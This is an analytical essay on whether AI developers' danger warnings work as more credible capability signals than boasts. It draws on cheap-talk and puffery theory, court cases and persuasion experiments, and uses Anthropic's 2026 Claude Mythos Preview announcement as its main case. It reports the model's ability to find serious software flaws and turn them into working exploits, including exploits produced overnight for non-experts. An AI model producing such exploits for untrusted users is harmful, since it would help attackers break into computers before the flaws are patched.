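# Why a danger warning can be a more credible signal of AI capability than a boast

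## The argument that a warning can advertise

When an AI developer publicly warns that its own model could cause serious harm (a danger warning), it also implies that the model is powerful. Critics of the industry have argued since at least 2023 that audiences believe this implication more readily than a direct statement that the model is highly capable (a boast), so a warning can serve as an advertisement. The argument concerns listeners who cannot inspect the model themselves.

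*Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement in which the American AI company Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, is an unusually clear case. Anthropic said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers use to break into computers. In a few weeks, its staff had used the new model to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

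The same day, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They reported a test in which a model had to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, meaning code that makes use of the flaws. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when the team repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training had also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning.

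Anthropic said it was holding the model back because of these abilities. It expected them to spread before long, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and said the consequences for "economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. It had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and wanted first to develop safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. That is five times the price Nolan (2026) reported in late May for Anthropic's newest Opus model. By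 then Anthropic was already promising to release a Mythos model widely within weeks.

Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, discussed the launch of Mythos in *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, a Core Memory podcast episode of 21 April 2026. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports him saying that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify that. He compared the launch to telling people that you have built a bomb, are about to drop it on them, and will sell them a shelter for $100 million. Anthropic's announcement had promised its partners $100 million in credits. Altman also acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were legitimate.

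Altman is a competitor, and he has also issued warnings. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The same newsletter carried a memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear". Altman is not a good authority on why Anthropic held its model back. His remark is better evidence that an experienced seller of AI thinks this kind of warning is good publicity.

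At least one prominent reader took the decision not to release the model as evidence of its capability, as the argument predicts. Newport recounts in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that superintelligent AI was arriving sooner than expected. But Friedman also had Anthropic's account of the thousands of flaws, and the same announcement boasted that the model outscored every earlier one on a range of coding tasks. His column therefore can't show how much of his alarm came from the warning rather than from these other claims.

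### How "criti-hype" changed its target

Altman was complaining about what is usually called criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term in a February 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". Richard Seymour quotes his definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was objecting to critics outside the companies, who took the industry's claims about its products at face value and then deplored the results.

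*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on how the United States might regulate AI products that do not work as their makers claim, uses the word in this original sense. It gives the good example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried in 2021 that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. The objection is that Merkley accepted the software's accuracy, which is what the manufacturers want buyers to do. A law based on his worry would protect people from an imaginary product, and could speed up sales of the real one wherever the law did not apply.

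Others had meanwhile begun to accuse the companies themselves. Brian Merchant published the column *Afraid of AI?* (2023) in the Los Angeles Times in late March 2023, the same week that Elon Musk and hundreds of AI researchers called for a pause in development. He told Tech Policy Press soon afterwards that he had noticed an apocalyptic theme in the talk about the new text and image generators. He thought OpenAI had the most to gain from it. In a passage that Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* reproduces, he wrote that a firm need not worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises".

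The word then came to cover this second complaint. Motherboard, the technology desk of Vice, credited Vinsel's essay in an undated podcast note but described criti-hype as a "kind of techno doomerism" that people voice when they are selling something. Seymour repeats Vinsel's definition and immediately applies it to AI insiders who warn about their own products. By October 2026 the definition no longer included the outside critic. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

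So the meaning has shifted, and anyone who cites Vinsel to support the charge against Anthropic or OpenAI is citing an essay about different people. The two groups also differ in what they know. A senator who repeats a manufacturer's claim has usually seen only what the public has seen. His criticism may spread the claim, but it adds no information about whether the product works. A developer has run its own model and seen the results, so its warning could convey knowledge that nobody outside the company has. That is why the warning might deserve belief, and also why listeners find it hard to tell whether it is true.

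### What makes a message informative

Economists study this kind of problem as signalling. A signal is something a sender says or does from which an audience infers a fact it cannot see directly. Suppose there are only two kinds of sender, a strong developer that has a leading model and a weak developer that does not. The audience wants to know which one is speaking.

How far a message should move the audience's belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which strong developers send it divided by the rate at which weak ones do. A message that both send equally often has a ratio of one and should not change the audience's belief. The message's tone, length and confidence matter only if they affect that ratio.

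An example with invented figures shows how a boast and a warning could differ. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 developers are strong, so a listener who has heard nothing yet should put the chance that a developer is strong at 30%. Nearly all developers boast, including 95% of the strong ones and 90% of the weak ones. Fewer developers issue warnings, and 40% of the strong ones do so compared with 10% of the weak ones.

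| Message | Strong developers who send it | Weak developers who send it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a sender is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast | 285 of 300 | 630 of 700 | about 1.06 | about 31% |
| Danger warning | 120 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 4 | about 63% |

Of the 915 developers that boast, 285 are strong, or about 31%. That is barely above the 30% of all developers that are strong, so the listener learns almost nothing from a boast. Of the 190 that warn, 120 are strong, or about 63%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the same result. It multiplies the odds before the message by the likelihood ratio. The odds that a developer is strong start at 3 to 7, and a warning multiplies them by 4, giving 12 to 7, or about 63%.

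In this example, a warning is good evidence that a developer is strong, even though most strong developers never issue one. Silence is also informative. Only 180 of the 810 developers that give no warning are strong, so hearing no warning lowers a listener's estimate that a developer is strong from 30% to about 22%.

This result depends on the assumed gap between the 40% of strong developers who issue warnings and the 10% of weak ones who do, and the arithmetic is no evidence that real developers behave this way. If 30% of weak developers issued warnings, a warning would raise belief only to about 36%. If 40% of them did, it would leave belief at 30% and be a weaker signal than the boast. The critics' argument therefore depends on whether strong developers do warn more often than weak ones, and on why they would.

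An audience can also misjudge the gap. Listeners who assume a likelihood ratio of four will be just as impressed when the true ratio is one. A warning can therefore work as an advertisement even when it provides no evidence of capability.

### The argument in five premises

Critics seldom set the argument out in full. Put together from the versions in circulation, it runs as follows.

1. Audiences discount boasts. Every developer has a reason to call its model the best, whether or not it is, and listeners know this.

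2. A warning seems to go against the speaker's interest. Companies do not normally tell customers that a product might hurt them. Seymour starts from this puzzle when he remarks that it seems "a strange publicity gambit" for an industry to say its product could wipe out humanity.

3. A warning seems to cost something. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said that holding Mythos back was "quite a costly" decision for Anthropic, because the model would probably have pushed its annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

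4. A warning invites checking. A company that says its model can break into every major operating system gives security researchers and governments a reason to find out whether it can.

5. Danger implies capability. A model that can do great harm must be able to do difficult things, and some of those things are worth paying for.

The premises about interest and cost include the word "seems" because the appearance of sacrifice is enough to persuade an audience, though a sound inference requires a real one. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the sacrifice Wiblin describes was real. It objects that he gives no source for the hundreds of billions, and suggests that Anthropic may have been building excitement before its stock market flotation about a model that was not ready to sell, in which case the company lost nothing by holding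 it back. The promise of a wide release less than two months later also makes the sacrifice look smaller than Wiblin supposed, though it does not make it zero.

An invitation to check a claim is also worth little if nobody can take it up. Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were "difficult to verify". They withheld the details because more than 99% of the flaws they had found still lacked a patch, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Instead, they published cryptographic hashes of documents describing the flaws. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that yields the same string. The team published the hashes in April and would reveal each document once the repair process was over, no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. Until then, readers mostly had to take Anthropic's word,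 but afterwards they would be able to confirm that the document existed in April and had not been changed since.

Critics tend to present the inference from danger to capability as a joke. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, observes that a technology able to end civilisation can surely deal with a few work emails. The inference was better supported for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to attack software. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. A customer who wanted a good programmer could therefore reasonably treat the warning as evidence of that skill. A forecast of human extinction is much less clearly informative to someone who wants help with email.

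Some of these premises matter more than others. Interest, cost and checking are separate reasons why a weak developer might warn less often than a strong one, and any of them could produce that difference by itself if it were strong enough. The link between danger and capability is essential, because without it an audience could believe a warning completely and conclude only that the model is hazardous. The discounting of boasts supports the comparison between warnings and boasts more than the claim that warnings are informative. If audiences believed boasts, a warning could still be informative, but developers would have less to gain from it.

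### Effect and motive

Critics often conflate the claim that warnings raise an audience's opinion of what a model can do with the claim that developers issue warnings for that purpose. Altman's phrase "fear-based marketing" suggests both. Jones is explicit about motive when he calls frightening predictions "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism".

The five premises require only that a warning has the effect of advertising, not that anyone intends it, and some of the argument's more careful proponents claim no more than that. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, writes that doomsday talk from Silicon Valley is part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". His example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon insisted that this was not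 a marketing stunt, and Serazio replies that a statement can raise a real alarm and advertise at the same time. Seymour is hostile to the industry but does not doubt that Coxon means what he says.

The claim about motive has drawn more criticism than the claim about effect. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, states the cynical version (an AI smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough for your business workflow) and then rejects it, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Even if he is right about developers' motives, that doesn't refute the claim about effect, because a sincere warning can impress customers as much as a calculated one.

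Alexander's evidence weakens the case for treating such warnings as information about a model. A man who gave a warning before he had a model would presumably have kept giving it whether his model turned out strong or weak. Warnings about AI in general, from people who have always held such views, may be honest and still have a likelihood ratio close to one. Anthropic's statement in April was potentially more informative because it concerned one model and named particular flaws, which a company without such a model would have had trouble producing.

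A promotional motive does not make a message worthless. In July 2026 Anthropic ran a commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI, and Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took it as a hint that AI could kill everyone. The commercial was, of course, meant to promote Anthropic. But job applicants also list their degrees to get hired, and employers are still right to consider those degrees because they are hard to fake.

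Motive can change how many weak developers issue warnings. If companies come to believe that warnings impress investors and customers, those with ordinary models have a reason to issue them too. As the 10% in the example rises towards 40%, a warning becomes weaker evidence of who has the better model.

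## Why boasts about capability are discounted

A developer can call its model the best in the world at no cost, and a listener who cannot inspect the model cannot detect a false claim. Economists call such a message cheap talk, and listeners have good reason to discount it. But cheap talk sometimes carries information, and some boasts do have a cost and can be checked.

### Cheap talk

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, that does not. Rayco has a demanding job for an able person and an easier one for someone less able. If Sally prefers the job that matches her ability, because she would be bored or overwhelmed in the other, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays more and Rayco finds it hard to monitor her work, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She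 will then say that her ability is high even if it isn't, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

An AI developer talking to possible investors or customers is usually in the same position as the Sally who wants the better-paid job. If listeners took "we have the strongest model" as a sign of strength, weak developers would gain by saying it too, until they said it as often as strong developers did and the likelihood ratio was one. Wolitzky (2024), in lecture notes also titled *Cheap Talk*, shows that no equilibrium is informative in the simplest case, where the listener makes a single yes-or-no choice and the speaker always wants a yes. An equilibrium here is a pattern of speaking and interpreting in which neither side would gain by changing its own behavior alone.

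*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes a speaker who wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. For example, a developer might want customers to think its model is somewhat better than it is, but not so much better that they give it work it will botch and then cancel their subscriptions. Crawford and Sobel proved that such a speaker cannot convey the exact truth, and that the listener can learn only the range in which it lies.

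In a standard version of their model, applied to AI, a system's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its developer always wants listeners to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Listeners therefore can't rely on exact claims. If they took them literally, a developer with a quality of 0.5 would claim 0.6, and if they learned to subtract 0.1, it would claim 0.7. They can still rely on two rough messages, with developers below 0.3 saying "modest" and those above it saying "strong". Listeners then estimate quality at the midpoint of each band, which is 0.15 for "modest" and 0.65 for "strong". A developer at exactly 0.3 wants listeners to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the messages. Developers below that point do better with "modest" and those above it with "strong".

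The more a developer wants to exaggerate, the less the word "strong" conveys. If the developer wants listeners to believe its capability is 0.2 higher than it is, the dividing line falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so nine developers in ten say "strong". At 0.25, the line reaches zero and every developer says "strong", so the word no longer gives listeners any information about capability.

How far to discount a boast therefore depends on what the developer would lose by overpromising. A company whose subscribers can leave next month has more reason for restraint than one raising money on a model that no outsider has used. Farrell and Rabin also concede that real people seem to lie less and question each other less than the theory predicts. That is a reason to expect a boast to carry a little information even where the incentives imply it should carry none, as in the earlier invented example, where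 its likelihood ratio was just above one.

### Why the law lets sellers exaggerate

American courts and regulators also discount vague sales praise, which they call puffery. *Persuasive Puffery* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2014) quotes a 1957 decision by the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices false advertising. The decision defined puffery as the "exaggerations reasonably to be expected of a seller" about a product's quality, where nobody can determine precisely whether they are true. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled on this ground that the pizza chain Papa John's could advertise "better ingredients". In 2008 another federal appeals court held in *Newcal Industries v. Ikon Office Solution* that puffery cannot support a lawsuit.

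Legally, a claim is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable buyer. Calling a product "better" doesn't specify how much better or by what measure, so a reasonable buyer has nothing definite to rely on. The law assumes that buyers know sellers make such claims and discount them.

AI companies accused of overstating their technology have defended their claims as puffery, meaning statements too vague for investors to rely on. In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, the Daily Journal reports, plaintiffs said the carmaker had misled them about the timeline, safety and capability of its self-driving technology. The court dismissed the complaint, partly because it found some of the statements to be puffery. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* describes a suit against the data company Innodata, whose AI platform the plaintiffs call "rudimentary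 software". Innodata argues that its description of the platform as "state-of-the-art" was puffery. Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, a guide for defence lawyers, says the argument is especially well suited to statements about AI capability because these tend to be aspirations more than verifiable facts.

These rulings show how courts assume buyers respond to puffery, but buyers may respond differently. It would be odd for sellers to keep paying for puffery if everyone ignored it, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh mention a study of 1,000 television advertisements in which 58% contained puffery.

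### How vague praise can inform

Chakraborty and Harbaugh explain how sales talk can influence buyers who don't take it at face value. A seller who praises one feature of a product gives up the chance to praise another. Buyers can infer that the praised feature is relatively strong and the neglected one relatively weak, even if they doubt that the praised feature is as good as the seller claims.

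Their worked example has a product with two attributes, which for an AI model could be coding and writing. One attribute has a quality of 3 and the other a quality of 1, but buyers don't know which is which. Half the buyers care mostly about coding, so they give it a weight of 3 and writing a weight of 1. The other half do the reverse. The price is 10, and a buyer's net value is the weighted sum of the two qualities minus the price.

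Before the seller says anything, buyers expect a quality of 2 on each attribute, so each buyer's net value is (3 × 2) + (1 × 2) − 10 = −2. Buyers also have reasons for or against buying that the seller can't see, so a negative value makes a purchase unlikely but not impossible. In the standard formula for such choices, the chance of a purchase at net value *v* is eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ), which is about 12% here.

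Now the seller praises the coding. Buyers who care about coding revise their value to (3 × 3) + (1 × 1) − 10 = 0, while those who care about writing revise theirs to (1 × 3) + (3 × 1) − 10 = −4.

| Buyer | Chance of buying with no message | Chance after the seller praises coding |
|---|---|---|
| Cares mostly about coding | 12% | 50% |
| Cares mostly about writing | 12% | 2% |
| Average | 12% | 26% |

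The praise more than doubles sales. It is also credible because praising the writing instead would have raised average sales by the same amount, so the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong attribute. The discouraging result about yes-or-no choices doesn't apply here because buyers want different things and the product can be good in more than one way.

The effect reverses when buyers are already likely to buy. At a price of 6 instead of 10, the chance of a sale is 88% with no message. Praise for the coding raises it to 98% among buyers who care about coding but lowers it to 50% among the rest. The average falls to 74%, so the seller does better to say nothing.

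The mechanism also fails if the seller knows what each buyer wants. A salesperson who praises coding to programmers and writing to novelists is pandering, and buyers who realise this ignore the praise. Wolitzky argues further that a seller that does equally well from either message has no reason to lie, but no reason to tell the truth either. A slight preference for one message, perhaps because its marketing staff enjoy talking about code, could then determine what it says, whatever the facts.

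Even when this kind of praise is credible, it doesn't show whether the product is good overall, which is what a boast is supposed to show. In another of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, a product has two attributes, each equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1, so buyers begin by expecting one half for each. If they hear that the first is better, they expect two thirds for the first and one third for the second. The total is still one, so they have learned only where the product is relatively good. Similarly, diners who hear that a restaurant serves the world's best hot dogs mostly learn that its hamburgers are not as good.

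Chakraborty and Harbaugh allow that a seller can credibly claim to be moderately good at everything, because it gives up a more focused claim to say so. But "ours is the most capable model in the world" is neither moderate nor focused. Their theory gives listeners a reason to pay attention when a developer chooses to praise its model's coding, but little reason to believe that the developer is strong.

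### Praise that sells without informing

Bao, Dukes and Xiao (2026), in *Puffery as Occlusion*, explain the popularity of puffery by treating it as pure noise that takes up a buyer's attention. A buyer who attends to slogans has less attention left for facts that might have sent her to a competitor. In their model, this works only if the buyer has limited attention and already leans towards the seller's product. The seller is protecting an existing preference, whereas Chakraborty and Harbaugh's seller is trying to win over people who would probably not have bought.

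If Bao and colleagues are right, a developer can profit from a boast even when buyers discount it completely. They argue that this undermines the legal case for tolerating puffery, which assumes that praise nobody believes is harmless. In a comparison with warnings, a boast's effect on sales would then be poor evidence of its effect on belief.

Field evidence shows that vague praise can affect sales, but not why. University of Missouri's *Why ‘charming’ matters* (2026) describes Michael Thomas's research on more than 219,000 Airbnb listings. Hosts often reword a description while the property stays the same, so Thomas could track how bookings changed with the wording. Adding words such as "charming", "cozy" or "lovely" raised bookings by roughly 0.2%, about as much as adding an objective claim about an amenity or the location. He found no sign in the reviews that guests regretted their choice.

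An increase of 0.2% is tiny, but it is similar to the effect of an objective claim, which counts against the view that buyers filter out praise and respond only to facts. Airbnb differs from the market for AI models, though, because guests can check a host's praise against photographs and earlier reviews, and will soon see the property. A host who exaggerates therefore risks more than a developer who praises a model it has not released.

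Buyers of online businesses seem hard to impress with boasts. Washington State University's *Exaggerated claims help online businesses sell faster but for less* (2025) describes a study by Chase Potter and Zhonghua Zhang of more than 2,100 listings on Flippa, a marketplace for websites and software companies. Listings with exaggerated claims such as "100% passive income" sold about 12% faster than others, but at prices 66% lower on average. The claims may not account for the whole price difference, since owners of weaker businesses may exaggerate more. Zhang suggests that buyers take exaggeration as a sign that the seller is in a hurry. On either explanation, a boast would be evidence against what it claims, with a likelihood ratio below one. However, experienced sellers with good records exaggerated more than first-time sellers, so exaggeration on Flippa isn't simply a sign of desperation.

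### Boasts that outsiders can check

The argument so far concerns claims that nobody can test. Economists also study cases in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these cases and cheap talk as opposite ends of a continuum, and boasts about AI fall at different points along it. "Our most capable model yet" is close to the cheap-talk end. A score on a named benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, is further from that end, because a false score can embarrass the developer if outsiders run the same test. A public demonstration is further still if the audience chooses the task.

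A boast backed by a mathematical proof is among the most credible a developer can make, because mathematicians can check the proof without trusting the company that produced it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proposed solution, produced by AI, to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI does seem to have solved the problem, though formal validation could take several years. A weak developer could claim to have solved the same problem, but could not supply a proof that works.

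When developers can prove their results, listeners can also learn from a developer's silence. The developer with the best score has a strong reason to publish it. Listeners then assume that the silent ones scored lower, which gives the second-best developer a reason to publish, and so on down the list. In practice, this process is incomplete because developers choose which benchmarks to report, and outsiders cannot rerun tests on models they cannot access. Still, an audience used to seeing scores can reasonably wonder why a company praises its model without publishing any.

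The law reinforces the difference by making companies liable for some specific falsehoods. Bloomberg Government reports that a federal court in Ohio, in a case about the lending company Upstart, distinguished puffery about AI from verifiable claims. *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers a Delaware decision that went further, under which a company that attracts investment by presenting its AI as a working product can be liable for fraud if the product does not work. The guide for defence lawyers also cautions that the puffery argument will not protect an aspirational statement that includes specific figures.

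Anthropic faced this problem when customers sued it over its claims about how much use its top-tier Claude plans allowed. On 6 November 2026, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed part of the case, *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, and let the rest continue. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* quotes him calling the advertising "plausibly misleading", which is enough for the suit to continue but is not a finding that Anthropic deceived anyone. The customers would have had much less to sue over if the company had promised only a generous plan.

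The first premise therefore holds for vague boasts, and a warning has an advantage only over those. A developer with a checkable achievement can announce it and may be believed at least as readily as one that issues a warning. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview came with a count of working Firefox exploits and descriptions of particular flaws, which would have been impressive even in an announcement that never mentioned danger. Some of the credibility that critics attribute to the warning may have come from these details.

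### Discounting too much

Listeners who learn to ignore AI companies can end up ignoring too much. When Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, many readers accused him of repeating chief executives' hype. One commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of his article, advised treating those executives' statements as "a weak data point" and listening instead to outside experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events), who expected far slower progress.

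In his October 2026 article, Todd compared each group's forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who took their prediction of six months to mean six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

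Some of the misses were large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of that year, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054.

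*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a survey of experts' forecasts, found the same gap between experts and executives before anyone could know who was right. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI laboratories were predicting. But the sceptics were right about some things. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. *2025 in AI predictions* also judged that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had probably been wrong about how much code AI would be writing, though it allowed that the true share might be high.

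Todd's scores are good evidence against assuming that an AI executive's predictions must be far from the truth, but weaker evidence that the predictions were informative. Someone who always forecasts rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid, and would have said the same thing before a slowdown. The comment on Todd's earlier article complained that Amodei had predicted something like human-level AI within two to three years and, 20 months later, was still saying two to three years. Todd's explanation for his own errors also has little to do with trusting executives, since the information he underweighted was largely public. He had been unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and his forecasts often split the difference between that trend and the slower one before it.

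The scores also concern the progress of the whole field. An investor who believed every executive in 2025 would have been nearly right about how fast AI was advancing, but would not have learned which company had the best model, because the leaders of strong and weak companies had the same reason to be enthusiastic.

Discounting an empty boast means leaving the estimate unchanged. Lowering it from 30% to 10% is as much an error as raising it, unless weak developers boast more often than strong ones, as weak sellers on Flippa may. The listener also needs a sound basis for the starting estimate. People who dismissed the executives in 2025 and relied on the superforecasters instead replaced a slightly optimistic source with a much too pessimistic one, when they could have looked at the benchmark scores.

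## Statements against the speaker's interest

A listener who can't check a claim can still ask why the speaker would make it. If a man selling a used car says its gearbox slips, the buyer will probably believe him without a test drive. Suppose 20 in every 100 sellers with a slipping gearbox admit it, while one in 100 sellers with a sound gearbox says the same thing by mistake. The admission then has a likelihood ratio of 20, even though most sellers with slipping gearboxes don't admit it. Sellers of both kinds are about equally likely to say the car runs beautifully, so that claim has a ratio close to one.

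This reasoning works only if the seller knows that the statement will hurt him and has no other reason to want the buyer to believe it. A dealer who points out the bad gearbox to sell a more expensive car is not speaking against his interest. A danger warning looks like the private seller's admission because companies usually lose sales when they tell customers that a product could hurt them. The second premise of the critics' argument relies on that resemblance. It is harder to determine whether a warning also serves the company's interest, as the dealer's remark serves his.

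### People who argue against themselves

In an experiment that Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published in 1966, people read a newspaper interview in which a convicted criminal argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. Other people read the same arguments from a respected public official. The criminal was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts, but when he argued for leniency, readers' opinions moved slightly the other way. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the experiment to illustrate that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

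A disreputable speaker can be convincing if he argues for something that would hurt him. This matters for AI companies because listeners have good reason to discount their praise of their own models.

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken refined the explanation in 1978 by separating two suspicions a listener may have about a speaker. The listener may suspect reporting bias, meaning that the speaker knows the truth but tells his audience what it wants to hear, or knowledge bias, meaning that he believes what he says but his background has distorted his view of the subject. In their study, people read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment. They found him more sincere, and the speech more persuasive, if they thought he had given it to a business audience rather than to environmentalists.

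If a developer loses customers by issuing a warning, that may clear it of reporting bias, but listeners can still suspect knowledge bias. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence years before he ran Anthropic. A listener can accept that he is sincere and still suspect that his long-standing worry makes him too quick to see danger in a new model, and therefore too quick to see power in it. The same warning would be harder to explain away if it came from a company that had always dismissed such fears.

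It also matters whose interest the speaker is harming. In *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (Petty, Fleming and colleagues, 2001), 66 students at Ohio State University read the opening of a letter about a scholarship, written by a Black student named Bill Johnston. In one pair of versions, he argued that he should receive the only scholarship available, or that a rival finalist should. In the other pair, he argued that the scholarships should go to minority students, or to the children of alumni, a group he did not belong to. Readers trusted him more when he gave up his own claim, but not when he argued against his group. Arguing against his group only surprised them, and in a second experiment this kind of surprise led people to examine the arguments more closely.

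Petty and colleagues had predicted this result because arguing against one's own group can look both unselfish and disloyal. The experiment was small, with only 16 or 17 students reading each version, but it suggests that a developer warning about its own model differs from one warning about AI in general. The first resembles Johnston giving up his scholarship, while the second speaks against its industry and shares any damage with its competitors. The parallel is loose because a company is also a group, and an employee who criticises its model could seem either candid or disloyal.

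Speaking against one's interest can earn trust that makes listeners less careful. Petty and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Joseph Priester and Richard Petty that varied both the quality of a speaker's arguments and whether his conclusion served his interest. When it went against his interest, readers trusted him more and distinguished less between strong and weak arguments. The effect appeared mainly among people who do not much enjoy thinking hard. People who do enjoy it examined the arguments whether or not the speaker's conclusion served his interest. A warning that sounds like an admission may therefore receive less scrutiny from the general public, even if it attracts more from security researchers. This puts the critics' second premise somewhat at odds with their fourth, that warnings invite checking.

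In all these experiments the speaker's interest was obvious, since a criminal would prefer lenient courts and a student would like free tuition. Participants didn't have to work out whether the speaker might secretly benefit from losing the argument, but someone listening to an AI company does.

### Advertisements that admit a flaw

Research on advertising is closer to the case of a company describing its own product. Marketing scholars call an advertisement two-sided if it mentions the product's faults as well as its merits. *Immediate and Delayed Effects of Message Sidedness* calls the results ambiguous, citing Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) among others. People find the source of a two-sided message more credible than that of a one-sided message, but they tend to like the message less. Researchers usually explain the gain in credibility much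 as Eagly and her colleagues would, by saying that an advertiser who admits a flaw seems to be reporting facts and not merely selling.

Credibility doesn't necessarily lead to sales. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants. The comparisons went well beyond advertising and measured effects on beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average correlation between two-sidedness and persuasion was practically zero (−0.002). O'Keefe and Hoeken left out Eisend's data because he had counted some groups of participants more than once.

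The effect varies widely around the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.277 and 0.273. If half of all listeners accepted the message, a correlation of 0.27 would mean that about 64% accepted the two-sided version and 36% the one-sided version. A correlation of −0.27 would reverse those figures. Mentioning a drawback can evidently make a message much more or much less persuasive, so the average is a poor guide to any particular warning.

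O'Keefe and Hoeken found that messages that raise an objection and leave it unanswered are slightly less persuasive on average than messages that never mention it. In the studies they reanalysed, messages that raised and answered an objection were more persuasive than messages that ignored it when the topic was not advertising, but the few studies of advertisements found no reliable difference. Anthropic followed its warning about Claude Mythos Preview with an explanation that it was restricting access and giving defenders a head start. That may have helped to persuade readers who took the announcement as a public safety notice, but the research gives little reason to expect the same of readers who took it as an advertisement. The reassurance also makes the announcement a less clear example of a company speaking against its own interest.

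### What a court would keep

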